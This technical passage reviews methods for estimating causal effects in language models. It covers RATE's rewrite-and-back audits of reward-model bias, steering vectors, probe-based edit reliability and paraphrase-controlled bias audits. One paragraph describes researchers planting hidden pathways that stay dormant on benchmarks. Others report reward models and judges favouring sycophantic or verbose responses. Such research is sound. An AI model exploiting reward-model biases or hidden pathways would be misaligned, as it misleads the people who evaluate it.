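In RATE, the language model first rewrites the text to have the other concept value and then rewrites the result back to the original value. The estimated effect is the difference in score between the two rewritten texts. Both have clean spelling because GPT-4o rewrote them.

Suppose a reward model adds 1 point for positive sentiment and 0.5 for clean spelling. The last column of the table shows a second reward model, which rewards clean spelling only in positive texts.

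| Text | Sentiment | Spelling | Spelling always counts | Spelling counts only in positive texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Negative | Typos | 0 | 0 |
| Rewrite | Positive | Clean | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Rewrite back | Negative | Clean | 0.5 | 0 |
| True counterfactual | Positive | Typos | 1 | 1 |

With the first reward model, the true effect of sentiment is 1. A single rewrite gives 1.5 − 0 = 1.5, and RATE gives 1.5 − 0.5 = 1.

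For a positive text with typos, a single rewrite instead underestimates the effect. The original scores 1 and its clean negative rewrite scores 0.5, so the estimate is 0.5. RATE again gives 1, because the rewrite back to positive scores 1.5. In a collection with equal numbers of positive and negative texts, all with typos, the errors of single rewrites would cancel. If only the negative texts had typos, the average estimate from single rewrites would be 1.25.

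Reber and colleagues therefore define separate averages for the two groups. Let R be the reward, W the concept (1 if present, 0 if absent), and Re(y, w) a rewrite of text y to the value w. The average effect on the treated (ATT) covers the n₁ texts that already have the concept, and the average effect on the untreated (ATU) covers the n₀ texts that lack it:

ATT estimate = mean over texts with W = 1 of R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

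ATU estimate = mean over texts with W = 0 of R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

ATE estimate = (n₁ · ATT estimate + n₀ · ATU estimate) / (n₁ + n₀)

The true effect can differ between the groups. A developer who worries that training will add flattery to plain responses needs the ATU, which is the average effect on responses that don't yet flatter.

The second rewrite also helps check the first. If rewriting changed only the sentiment, a text rewritten to be positive and then rewritten back would score the same as the original. In the example, it scores 0.5 higher. Reber and colleagues found that the distribution of scores from ArmoRM, a widely used reward model, shifted after GPT-4o changed the sentiment of a set of dialogue responses and then changed it back.

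### The two assumptions

The theorem behind RATE divides a text's properties into the concept W, properties Z that rewriting never affects (such as the topic), and properties ξ that it may affect (such as spelling). It makes two assumptions:

1. Each rewrite draws a new ξ from the same distribution, whichever way it changes the concept.
2. The reward is a sum, R = R₁(W, Z) + R₂(ξ), so the value of ξ doesn't depend on W or Z. (Both parts may also depend on the prompt.)

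If the texts are a random sample and the reward is bounded, all three estimates are then unbiased and approach the true averages as the sample grows. They are unbiased because the expected value of R₂ is the same for the rewrite and the rewrite back, so it cancels in the difference, leaving R₁(1, Z) − R₁(0, Z). The effect of sentiment may still vary with the topic, because R₁ depends on both W and Z.

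The second reward model in the table violates the additivity assumption. RATE estimates an effect of 1.5 − 0 = 1.5, no better than a single rewrite, although the true effect on this text is 1. 1.5 would be correct for a text without typos. Language models seldom make typos, so a developer might care more about the effect on such texts, but it isn't the effect on the texts in the collection.

The assumption about direction fails if the off-target change varies with the concept. Suppose GPT-4o makes positive rewrites wordier and negative ones terser, and the first reward model adds 0.2 for wordiness. If the original is terse, the rewrite scores 1.7 and the rewrite back 0.5, so RATE estimates 1.2, which includes the 0.2 for wordiness. The round-trip check doesn't reveal this error because rewriting back removes the extra words, so the original and the rewrite back differ only by the 0.5 due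 to spelling.

The same assumption requires the second rewrite to leave ξ with the same distribution as the first. Typos don't behave this way unless GPT-4o always corrects them, because a corrected typo stays corrected. If each rewrite fixed a text's typos with probability one half, half of the first rewrites would be clean, but three-quarters of the second rewrites would be. RATE would then estimate an effect of 0.875 for the negative texts and 1.125 for the positive ones. The average over groups of equal size would still be 1, but rewriting alone would cause the difference between the groups.

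### Tests with planted correlations

In one test, the concept is whether a film review begins with a vowel, which should have no effect on its score. The published samples that begin with a vowel contain scrambled spellings such as "moive", and the others don't. One starts with "Imagine that you aer asked by yoru date" and has an ArmoRM score of 0.064. GPT-4o changed the first word to "Picture" and fixed the spelling, which raised the score to 0.096. Changing the first word back to "Imagine" gave 0.095. If we compare the original with the first rewrite, starting with a vowel lowers the score by an estimated 0.032. RATE compares the two rewrites instead, which gives an estimated drop of 0.001.

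Across the four published reviews of this kind, the average estimate is −0.018 with one rewrite and 0.0001 with two. But two of the four rewrites still begin with a vowel (for example, GPT-4o changed "Up until" to "Until"). For those two reviews, RATE would give an estimate near zero even if the first letter mattered.

Another test uses DistilBERT, a small language model trained to classify sentiment, as the reward model. Reber and colleagues assume that a review's length has almost no effect on its output. They drew samples of more than 9,000 film reviews, raising the share of long reviews among the positive ones from 50% to 100% and lowering it among the negative ones from 50% to 0%. At that extreme, every long review is positive and every short one is negative, so the difference between their average outputs is large. RATE's estimate stayed close to zero throughout.

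The true effect in both tests is about zero, so they can't show whether RATE underestimates real effects. In a third test, on 5,148 responses scored by ArmoRM, Reber and colleagues varied the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. RATE's estimate stayed stable, while the difference in averages changed. But the true effect was unknown, and a method that always found half of it would have been just as stable, so this test doesn't rule out underestimation either.

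### Findings on real reward models

Reber and colleagues then compared three reward models. For FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, the difference in averages overstated the effect of length. NCSOFT's OffsetBias model, designed to remove several suspected biases of FsfairX, no longer rewarded length but now penalised complexity. ArmoRM showed little length bias and did not penalise complexity. Reber and colleagues conclude that reports of length bias may mostly reflect correlations in the evaluation data. Rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60, so the method is cheap enough for routine use.

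They also published randomly sampled texts with ArmoRM's scores for the original, the rewrite and the rewrite back. The table gives the effects of length estimated from these scores for eight answers from a question-and-answer forum.

| Subject of the answer | Original | One rewrite | Two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shooter games | Short | 0.038 | 0.007 |
| Solid-state drives | Short | 0.040 | 0.010 |
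| Aluminium foil | Short | 0.017 | −0.009 |
| Industrialisation | Short | 0.022 | 0.007 |
| Baseball and cricket | Long | 0.008 | −0.007 |
| Gravity | Long | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| The website Digg | Long | 0.024 | −0.003 |
| Hurricanes | Long | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Average | | 0.019 | 0.002 |

With one rewrite, ArmoRM appears to reward length in all eight cases, but with two rewrites the average effect is within one standard error (0.003) of zero. Much of this difference is probably because the short answers are informally written and GPT-4o tidied them as it lengthened them.

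RATE seems much less suitable for estimating the effect of helpfulness. One response in the sample summarises the treatments for anxiety and scores 0.164. GPT-4o's unhelpful version, "There are pills and talking," scores 0.047. When GPT-4o had to make this version helpful again, it asked for more details, and the result scored 0.040. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of 0.117, while RATE compares the two rewrites and gives −0.007.

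The first rewrite removed the information that made the response helpful. GPT-4o also did not have the prompt, which Reber and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation for attributes like helpfulness. The average over the seven helpful responses in the sample is 0.038 with one rewrite and −0.0002 with two. Some of that difference may be a legitimate correction, but judging from the texts, the second rewrite often seems to have failed to restore helpfulness. Before using RATE, one should therefore check that the second rewrite restores the concept's original value.

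In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) applied RATE to four other reward models and to three language models that judge pairs of responses. They used 100 queries for each of five features, and people judged the same pairs of rewritten texts. The models favoured the version with a list or similar structure in 89.5% of cases and the more verbose version in 60.1%. The language-model judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Overall, the models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs.

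The human judgements help to interpret the effects. The reward models strongly prefer structure, but people mostly do too, so this preference isn't clearly a fault. Comparing the models with people also helps account for some off-target changes, since people can respond to those changes too. In one example, the longer version of a sentence about exercise also mentions jogging, 30 minutes a day and cortisol. Rewriting twice wouldn't separate the effect of length from that of the added detail, because shortening the text would tend to remove the detail.

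*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) deals with rewriting artefacts inside the reward model. It trains an encoder, partly on controlled rewrites, to recognise attributes such as length and confidence in the reward model's representations. An extra training term captures changes that the rewrites have in common, so that the encoder doesn't attribute them to length or confidence. The method then reduces the reward model's dependence on selected attributes. This raised accuracy on three bias benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points on average, though these gains come from the whole method, not just the artefact term. Like RATE, the term targets changes common to different rewrites, so the encoder could still treat extra detail that appears only in longer texts as part of length.

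### Errors that remain in single effects

The theorem's proof holds the text fixed and averages over possible rewrites, so under its assumptions, RATE's estimate is correct on average even for a single text. But a researcher usually rewrites each text only once and then back once. If random changes in wording move each score up or down by 0.2, a true effect of 1 can come out as 0.6, 1 or 1.4 for a single text.

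Rewriting twice can even make this noise worse. Let b be the systematic error of a single rewrite and σ² the variance of its random error. If the random errors of the two rewrites are independent, the expected squared errors are

one rewrite: b² + σ²

two rewrites: 2σ²

RATE is therefore more accurate for a single text only if b² is larger than σ². With σ = 0.2 and b = 0.5, as in the spelling example, the typical error falls from 0.54 to 0.28. With b = 0.1, it rises from 0.22 to 0.28. In practice the second rewrite starts from the first and keeps much of its wording, so the errors are probably correlated and partly cancel. Repeating the procedure several times for the same text and averaging the results would reduce the remaining error.

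Repetition doesn't help with errors that recur for a given text. Suppose clean spelling raises the reward more for positive answers than for negative ones when the question is formal, and less when it is casual. For badly spelled answers, RATE would then overestimate the effect of sentiment when the question is formal and underestimate it when the question is casual, even if its average estimate was correct.

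The rewrite back may also express the concept more strongly than the original did. One film review in the sample praises the acting but calls the story a jumble. After being rewritten as negative and then back to positive, the review describes a "beautifully crafted film" and a "masterful blend of narratives". RATE compares the negative version with this enthusiastic review, so it estimates the effect of stronger praise than the original's qualified praise.

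### Residualizing the rest of the text

In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) leave the unintended changes in the texts and try to correct for them statistically. Their method is meant for experiments in which people react to texts, for example by rating the civility of a comment at a council meeting.

They vary the texts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's internal activations into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. While the language model writes a reply to a given text, they strengthen one feature:

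new activation = a + α · ‖a‖ · d

Here a is the original activation, d is the direction of the feature, and α sets the strength. In one example, the feature represents insults and the text asks a city council to ban leaf blowers. With α = 0, the reply supports the ban. With α = 0.5, it mocks the speaker's "failed attempts at relevance", but is also much shorter and no longer supports the ban. Any difference in how people rate the two replies would reflect all these changes.

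The standard remedy is to control for the rest of the text with a text embedding. But the embedding also contains the insults, so it predicts the treatment almost perfectly. This violates the positivity condition, which requires texts with any given covariates to have some chance of either treatment value. Propensity matching has the same problem with text.

Feldman and colleagues therefore residualize the embedding, which means removing the information about the treatment before using the embedding as a control. One version predicts each dimension from the treatment and subtracts the prediction. The other drops the first principal component, the direction along which the embeddings vary most, because it holds much of the treatment information. They prove that the remaining bias is at most 2Lδ, where L limits how fast the outcome changes with off-target features, and δ limits how much these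 features still differ between the groups after controlling. (Their proof in fact gives the tighter bound Lδ.)

The test used 300 texts from each of three datasets: council meetings, political advertisements and Reddit comments. Three language models replied to each text at 25 steering strengths for each of nine features per model and dataset, producing 607,500 replies. The treated texts were the 20% with the highest measured strength of the feature, and the untreated texts were the 20% with the lowest. The outcomes were simulated, with a true average effect of 5. The table shows the average size of the bias, excluding features that steered poorly.

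| Language model | Full embedding | Each dimension residualized | First component dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.25 | 1.22 | 1.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.89 | 1.44 | 1.01 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 4.08 | 1.58 | 1.13 |

Controlling for the full embedding loses most of the effect. Residualizing recovers much of it, but the bias of 1 to 1.6 is still 20% to 32% of the true effect. Dropping the first component was also more robust than residualizing each dimension. For the features that steered poorly on Qwen, dropping the component gave an average bias of 0.80, while residualizing each dimension gave 379 because some runs failed badly.

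These results provide little evidence about whether the method removes the bias that steering creates. Feldman and colleagues simulated the outcomes from the treatment and the residualized embeddings, so the off-target differences that residualizing removes did not affect them. Simply comparing the two groups' average outcomes might also have worked well here, but they don't report that comparison.

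With real outcomes, residualizing each dimension could leave this bias in place. When the treatment has two values, residualizing subtracts each group's average from that group's values. Suppose insults lower a reply's civility rating by 1 point, and insulting replies are also shorter, which lowers it by another 0.5. Afterward, both groups have the same average length, so a linear regression that controls for length still attributes the full 1.5 points to insults. Dropping the first component keeps the group differences in the other dimensions, so it can correct for the shorter replies to the extent that length is reflected in those dimensions.

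## Testing whether a representation edit changes only the intended concept

Unintended changes, such as corrected typos, are easy to see in a rewritten text but hard to notice in an edited representation. For example, editing the representation of a restaurant review to change the service from negative to positive might leave traces of a rude waiter, or it might also make the food seem better. An edit is complete if it fully changes the intended concept, and selective if it leaves other properties unchanged.

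Suppose service has a true effect of 1 star and the model responds linearly. An edit that changes service by only 60% of the intended amount gives an estimate of 0.6. An edit that changes service fully but also improves the food might give 1.5. An edit with both faults could give 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, which looks accurate only because the errors nearly cancel.

### Measuring completeness and selectivity

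*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measures both properties with probes, which are small classifiers that predict a concept's value from a representation. Many editing methods already use a probe to choose the direction of the edit, and that probe can't also be used to evaluate the result, so Canby and colleagues train separate validation probes on different data.

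The test sentences resemble "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door," where a language model must choose between "locks" and "lock". The target property is the grammatical number of the subject ("boy", singular). The other property is the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys", plural), which should not affect the verb.

For an edit that sets a new value, such as making the subject plural,

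completeness = 1 − TV(p, target)

Here TV is the total variation distance, p is the validation probe's prediction after the edit, and the target puts all the probability on the new value. The formula reduces to the probability that the probe assigns to the new value. For an edit that erases a property with k values, the target is an even split:

completeness = 1 − k/(k − 1) · TV(p, even split)

If the probe still gives "singular" a probability of 0.8 after erasure, the distance is 0.3 and completeness is 0.4. Selectivity compares the probe's predictions for the other property before and after the edit:

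selectivity = 1 − TV(after, before) / m

where m is the largest distance possible from the earlier prediction. If the probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.7, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9 = 0.78. Canby and colleagues average each measure over the test texts and combine the averages in a harmonic mean:

reliability = 2 · completeness · selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but a reliability near zero. A reliability of 0.72 could mean completeness of 0.9 and selectivity of 0.6, or the reverse, so anyone estimating effects should check completeness and selectivity separately.

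The sentences came from a collection of more than a million from Wikipedia. Canby and colleagues used 40% of the sentences to train the validation probes, 40% to train the editing methods and 20% for testing. In the validation probes' data, they made the grammatical number of the two nouns independent, so that a probe for one noun wouldn't partly rely on the other. In the final layer, the probes were right about the subject's number 97.3% of the time and about the other noun's number 94.4% of the time.

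### Setting a value compared with erasing it

The table shows the reliability of six methods in each model's final layer, at the strength that gave the best score. INLP and RLACE erase the subject's number by linear projection. AlterRep builds on INLP but pushes the representation to the new value's side of each linear classifier. The last three methods also set a value by following the gradient of a nonlinear probe.

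| Method | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (erases) | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| RLACE (erases) | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.63 | not tested | not tested |
| AlterRep (sets) | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| FGSM (sets) | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| PGD (sets) | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.94 | not tested | not tested |
| AutoAttack (sets) | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.94 | not tested | not tested |

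The gradient methods did best on every model except BERT, and Canby and colleagues conclude that nonlinear edits are almost always more reliable than linear ones. All the nonlinear methods set a value rather than erase the concept, so the results don't show that setting a value is better in itself. Among the linear methods, AlterRep clearly beat erasure on BERT but did worse than INLP on all three Pythia models.

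Erasure can score poorly on completeness even when it removes all the information about a concept. If it moves every representation to a point where the probe predicts "singular" with a probability of 0.9, completeness is only 0.2. Canby and colleagues defend this scoring by arguing that the explained model, like the probe, never trained on erased representations, so it might also treat the erased texts as singular. The edit would then have changed the value for plural texts and done little to singular ones.

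These scores don't cover the newest erasure methods. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) found in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* that mean projection and LEACE remove information in a more targeted way than INLP. Selectivity here also covers only one other property, whether one noun is singular or plural, so an edit could change the tense or the topic without lowering the score.

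The gradient methods come from research on adversarial attacks, which fool classifiers with small changes to their input. An attack on one classifier often fools another, so an edit could fool the validation probe without giving the representation the features of a real plural subject. Canby and colleagues got a similar ranking of methods with linear validation probes, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The edits that set a value also nearly always changed which verb the model gave the higher probability, though after an edit in the final layer, little computation remains that could keep it from affecting the output.

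Stronger edits were generally more complete but less selective. On Pythia-160M, the gradient methods affected the choice of verb most at strengths above the most reliable one. A researcher who picks the strength that changes the output most would therefore tend to include more unintended changes in the estimate.

### Information that the model never uses

A probe may detect information that has no influence on the explained model's output. Suppose two numbers in a representation, a and b, are both 1 for men and −1 for women. The probe uses only a, while a hiring model computes its score from b. An edit that changes only a would be complete according to the probe, but the score would stay the same. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that gender has no effect. Probe-based tests of selectivity have the same weakness, because a probe can register a change that doesn't affect the output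 or miss one that does.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar objection to edits based on probes. Its method instead moves the hidden state in the direction that most increases the model's own score for "are" relative to "is". On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M, it had higher reliability than earlier methods by Canby and colleagues' measures. The method may be useful for controlling a model, but using it to estimate a concept's effect would be circular, because an edit designed to change the output will change it whether or not the output depends on the concept.

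A better test is whether later computation uses the edited value as it would use one the model computed itself. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) trained language models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the resulting state after each one. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. A simple classifier could recover this bit from later layers with more than 96% accuracy, but Shih and colleagues don't count this as evidence that the model uses the bit.

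Instead, they flipped the bit inside the model, within a 16-dimensional subspace, and left the written text unchanged. They knew the rules, so they could work out what the next bit should be after the edit. The model gave that bit 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under another. With edits in random 16-dimensional subspaces, it did so about 2% of the time. When they changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly, so the edit had not simply pushed the model towards a fixed answer.

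Restaurant reviews have no such rules. A rough equivalent would be to ask a language model several questions about an edited review, such as whether the diner complained about the staff and whether they probably left a tip.

### Turning an edited representation back into text

Avitan and colleagues make unintended changes visible by converting the edited representation into text. They encode a short biography and edit the gender in its representation. A language model trained to reconstruct texts from their representations then generates a first draft. A second model compares the draft's representation with the edited one and revises the text, and repeats this step 20 times.

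One biography describes a Florida lawyer named Barry Wax. MiMiC gives men's representations the same average and spread as women's. Its edit produced a text about "Ms. Wax" but added practice areas that the original doesn't mention, including employment and family law. A stronger version of the edit produced a text about a "Ms. Barry" who works entirely in family law, including child custody. After LEACE erased gender, the text still referred to "his practice".

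Human judges confirmed that MiMiC usually changed the gender. They took 86% of the edited men's biographies to be about women, up from 10% before the edit, and 82% of the edited women's biographies to be about men, up from 3%. After erasure with LEACE, however, they took 66% of the women's biographies to be about men, up from 11%, and found the gender unclear in only 8%. This may be partly because the reconstruction model usually has to choose a pronoun and might default to "he".

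Avitan and colleagues also compared word frequencies in texts reconstructed from edited and unedited representations. Changing the gender from male to female made words such as "maternal" and "domestic" more common and "enterprise" and "hardware" less common. In doctors' biographies, "Dr." often became "Ms." Changing the gender from female to male made "developer" more common. These shifts look like the confounding problem described earlier, in which part of the effect of profession is counted as an effect of gender.

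In a single text, it is hard to tell which changes come from the edit, because the reconstruction model sometimes alters numbers and places even without one. For example, both versions of the Wax biography that describe a woman date the lawyer's award to 2016, while the original gives 2017–2018. The reconstruction model also tends to write ordinary prose. On a language model's measure of unpredictability, the edited biographies scored 18.3 to 19.1, close to the unedited reconstructions (18.2) and below the originals (22.6). Fluent text is therefore weak evidence that the edited representation resembles that of a real text. A stricter check would run the explained model on the reconstructed text and compare its output with the output on the edited representation.

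### The expected output by an unnatural route

A steering vector is a direction that researchers multiply by a strength α and add to a model's activations. The direction is often the difference between the average activations with and without a concept. Adding this difference with α = 1 is one of the edits compared earlier, so a steering vector can serve as an approximate counterfactual. But researchers usually choose α by how well it changes the output, which can move the activations far from any that a text would produce.

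Shih and colleagues also steered their state-tracking model. The steering vector produced the target state on 64.3% of held-out examples, but only 5.7% to 13.4% of its squared length lay in the subspace that carries the bit. A random direction in 3,584 dimensions would be expected to have far less, about 0.4%. The steering edit was 2.19 times as large as the direct edit and had a cosine similarity of 0.254 with it. Its component along the direct edit was therefore about 56% as large as the direct edit (2.19 × 0.254), and its change in other directions was much larger. We can't tell from the success rate which of these changes produced the target state.

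They then tested steering on two ordinary tasks, changing verbs to the past tense with Qwen and translating English into Spanish with Llama. The prompts contained examples with shuffled answers, and steering was meant to restore the right answer. The effects below are relative to the effect of copying in the activations from a correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one.

| Edit at a single layer | Qwen | Llama |
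|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Steer by as much as the prompts naturally differ | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Steer at the chosen strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

The effective steering vectors were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as long as the typical difference between the two prompts' activations. In Qwen, a vector from a different task, scaled to the same length, worked at least as well. An effect estimated this way would depend mostly on the choice of α. Shih and colleagues tested only one task and one layer per model, which they chose because steering worked well there. The natural information may be spread over other layers or words.

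Adding a steering vector for a concept can also make a model express that concept less. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, studied vectors for single attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. One vector in Qwen 2.5 14B gave a wealth-seeking answer a higher score than another answer 97% of the time, but adding it made the model less wealth-seeking, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. The researchers found such inverted vectors for all 15 combinations of three models and five concepts. If a vector for friendly service were inverted, adding it could lower the predicted rating, which could be mistaken for evidence that friendly service itself lowers the rating.

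A probe on the edited head wouldn't detect this problem, because the concept's score there rises as intended. Torop and colleagues therefore measured how steering changes the concept's score in later heads. The sign of the average change correctly classified 82% of 90 selected vectors as regular or inverted. Reversing the vectors whose average change was negative improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments. Inverted vectors seem to matter in practice, although the search for them doesn't show how common they are.

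An individual effect compares the outputs on two texts. An edit that changes the output in the expected direction doesn't show that a real text would produce the edited state or the same output. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that almost surely no prompt produces exactly the same activation as steering does. The theorem rules out only exact equality, so a steered activation could still differ negligibly from a natural one. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered activations come to natural ones.

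*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of edit move representations away from their natural distribution, and that this shift can be harmless or "pernicious". In the pernicious case, the edit activates pathways that natural inputs don't.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created such cases deliberately. They added pathways to four language models that stay inactive on every benchmark prompt but can change the answer when an edit puts the model in an unusual state. Switching the pathways off shows which successful edits depended on them. When the task was to choose between "he" and "she", distance from natural representations was worse than chance at identifying these edits, because they tended to be closer to natural representations than the other successful edits.

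Their alternative is to rerun the model with each later neuron restricted to its range in natural runs with the same answer:

lost share = (original margin − restricted margin) / typical natural margin

If "she" leads "he" by 3 after an edit but by only 1 under the restriction, and the typical margin is 4, the lost share is (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. When the pathways pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, the lost share ranked a successful edit that depended on a pathway above one that didn't in 82% to 100% of comparisons. When only the combination of neuron values was unusual, this fell to 39–70% on the three larger models.

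Edits optimised to produce a certain answer were especially prone to working through planted pathways. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of their successes came mainly from planted pathways when those pathways visibly affected individual neurons. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on neurons outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% for optimised verb-agreement edits that had to avoid the directions that normally carry the subject's number. The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia are only partly reassuring, because the measure often misses neuron values that are normal individually but unusual in combination.

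## Audits of models where no true counterfactual exists

Auditors of hiring or medical models usually have real texts and an edited version of each, but no true counterfactuals to check the edits against. They can still compare an edit's effect with that of a control edit, with biases found by other means, or with the explanations the model generates for its answers.

### Paraphrases as a control

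Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, took 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, and kept only cases where the patient's gender is clinically irrelevant. When they swapped all the gender words, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they reworded one sentence without changing its meaning, the model changed 14.1%. Most of the 14.9% may therefore reflect how easily any new wording changes this model's answers, rather than gender bias.

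A gender swap is one of many possible versions of the treatment, and it always changes the wording along with the gender. Yang and colleagues use a paraphrase as a placebo to estimate the effect of new wording alone. The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the concept edit, because larger paraphrases change more answers. Paraphrasing 5% of the tokens in patients' messages changed 6% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers about whether the patient could manage at home, and paraphrasing 60% changed 14%. So they had GPT-5.2 revise each paraphrase until it matched the size of the concept edit. In one 58-token message, swapping the gender changes a single token, so the paraphrase also changes one, from "somewhat intense ache" to "fairly intense ache".

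For each text, they then compute

excess = D(original, concept edit) − D(original, paraphrase)

where D is a distance between the model's answer probabilities on two texts. A one-sided paired t-test checks whether the mean excess is above zero. Their main distance is the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

D(P, Q) = ½ · KL(P‖M) + ½ · KL(Q‖M), with M = (P + Q)/2

KL(P‖M) is the sum of P · log₂(P/M) over the possible answers. D is 0 if the two texts have identical answer probabilities and 1 if they never get the same answer.

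Suppose an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. The divergence is 0.02, but the answer is still "yes", so a flip rate doesn't count the change. In simulations, divergences detected moderate effects almost every time, while flip rates detected them little more often than the 5% expected from false alarms. Flip rates are least useful when nearly all answers are the same, as when Llama-3.1-8B recommended tests or a referral for 99 of 100 patients. However, divergences require answer probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide.

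### Two medical audits with a control added

Yang and colleagues reanalysed MedPerturb, a study that reported that gender and writing style influence language models' medical advice more than human experts' advice. They used 100 patient cases, three yes-or-no questions and two Llama 3.1 models. The four edits to the cases swapped the patient's gender, removed it, added uncertain phrases such as "I think", or added colourful language. With five measures, there were 120 tests, of which 5 were significant after correction for multiple testing. All five were for colourful language on the smaller model, so no test of gender was significant.

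Even the colourful result is uncertain. These edits typically changed more than half the tokens, and many of the paraphrases used as a control changed fewer, so the control was often too weak. For the gender edits, 98% of the paraphrases matched the share of tokens changed to within half a percentage point.

An audit needs a paraphrase control as well as a test of whether an effect exceeds the randomness of the model's sampling. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 had effects that exceeded sampling randomness, but only 2 of those 14 also exceeded the paraphrase control. The two tests use different statistics, so the control may not explain the whole difference. Reusing the sampler's noise, as Gumbel-based methods do, would therefore not replace a paraphrase control.

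The second reanalysis concerns Q-Pain, a set of 50 descriptions of patients in pain. GPT-2 Large had appeared to deny treatment more often to some groups, especially Asian men. Yang and colleagues compared all 28 pairs of eight race and gender combinations and found significant differences in 5. For four of these five, a paraphrase of matching size also had a significant effect, which they take as a reason to doubt that race was the cause.

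That argument is weaker than the paired test. Two significant effects can differ greatly in size or go in opposite directions, and Yang and colleagues did not test the difference between them. The largest gap was between Asian men and Hispanic men, with the probability of denial 2.9 percentage points higher for Asian men. Attributing this gap to wording would require showing that paraphrases produce a similar gap in the same direction.

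### Small effects in a consistent direction

The paired test compares how far outputs move, regardless of direction. Suppose changing patients from men to women lowers each one's probability of treatment by 0.05, while a paraphrase raises or lowers it by 0.10 at random. The paraphrase moves every output further, so the test shows no excess effect from changing gender. But over 1,000 patients, the paraphrases' effects roughly cancel out, while changing gender leads to about 50 fewer treatments.

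Yang and colleagues use a signed regression to detect such effects:

Δ = β · d + error

Δ is the output on the gender-swapped text minus the output on the control, and d is +1 for a change from man to woman and −1 for the reverse. With equal numbers in both directions,

β = ½ · (mean Δ for men changed to women − mean Δ for women changed to men)

Any effect the paraphrase has equally on both groups cancels out when they are compared. The concept's effect can be smaller than the paraphrase's, as long as it is consistent enough to distinguish from noise.

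One audit applied the method to Bias in Bios, a collection of short online biographies labelled with gender and occupation. Qwen3-32B classified each of 4,472 people as a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by 0.485, which multiplies the odds by 0.62. The effect is clearly statistically significant, and a second set of biographies gave nearly the same estimate. But the log-odds vary between biographies with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, so changing the gender rarely changed the answer. It did so only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing the biography did. A bias of this size matters mainly for people whose occupation the model is already unsure about.

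The direction of the effect also matters for the null result on DiscrimEval, a benchmark of 70 decisions, each about a person whose age, race and gender are stated. On Llama-3.1-70B, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a "yes" by 1.00 on average. None of the 14 demographic contrasts exceeded the paraphrase control, but those tests all measured the size of the changes without their direction, whereas the 1.00 average accounts for direction. Yang and colleagues left out the regression because every contrast starts from the same reference profile, a white man aged 60. They also had log-odds for the paraphrases, so they could have tested whether rewording shifts the decisions equally far in the same direction. Without that test, the null result provides little evidence about whether the model systematically favours one group.

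### What a null result leaves open

On the MedQA questions, the gender swap flipped 0.8 percentage points more answers than the paraphrase (p = 0.27). This implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the data are also compatible with an excess of 3 points. A 70-billion-parameter model changed fewer answers overall, but it changed more after the swap than after the paraphrase (7.4% against 6.0%, p = 0.04). The MedPerturb tests used only 100 cases and a strict threshold, so they could miss even larger effects.

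Paraphrases can also set too high a threshold for detecting an effect. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that rewording a patient's complaint may change its emphasis or how reliable the patient sounds, and a doctor might reasonably respond to that. They therefore read a null result as "indistinguishable from the control" rather than as showing no effect.

The choice of control can decide the verdict, especially if all edits go in the same direction. Yang and colleagues also ran the regression on Q-Pain, changing white patients to Black or Asian ones. Their alternative control adds a fixed sentence, "This patient record has been reviewed." These are the estimated effects on GPT-2 Large's log-odds of treatment:

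| Change | Against paraphrases | Against the fixed sentence |
|---|---|---|
| White to Black | +0.117 | +0.034 |
| White to Asian | −0.004 | −0.087 |

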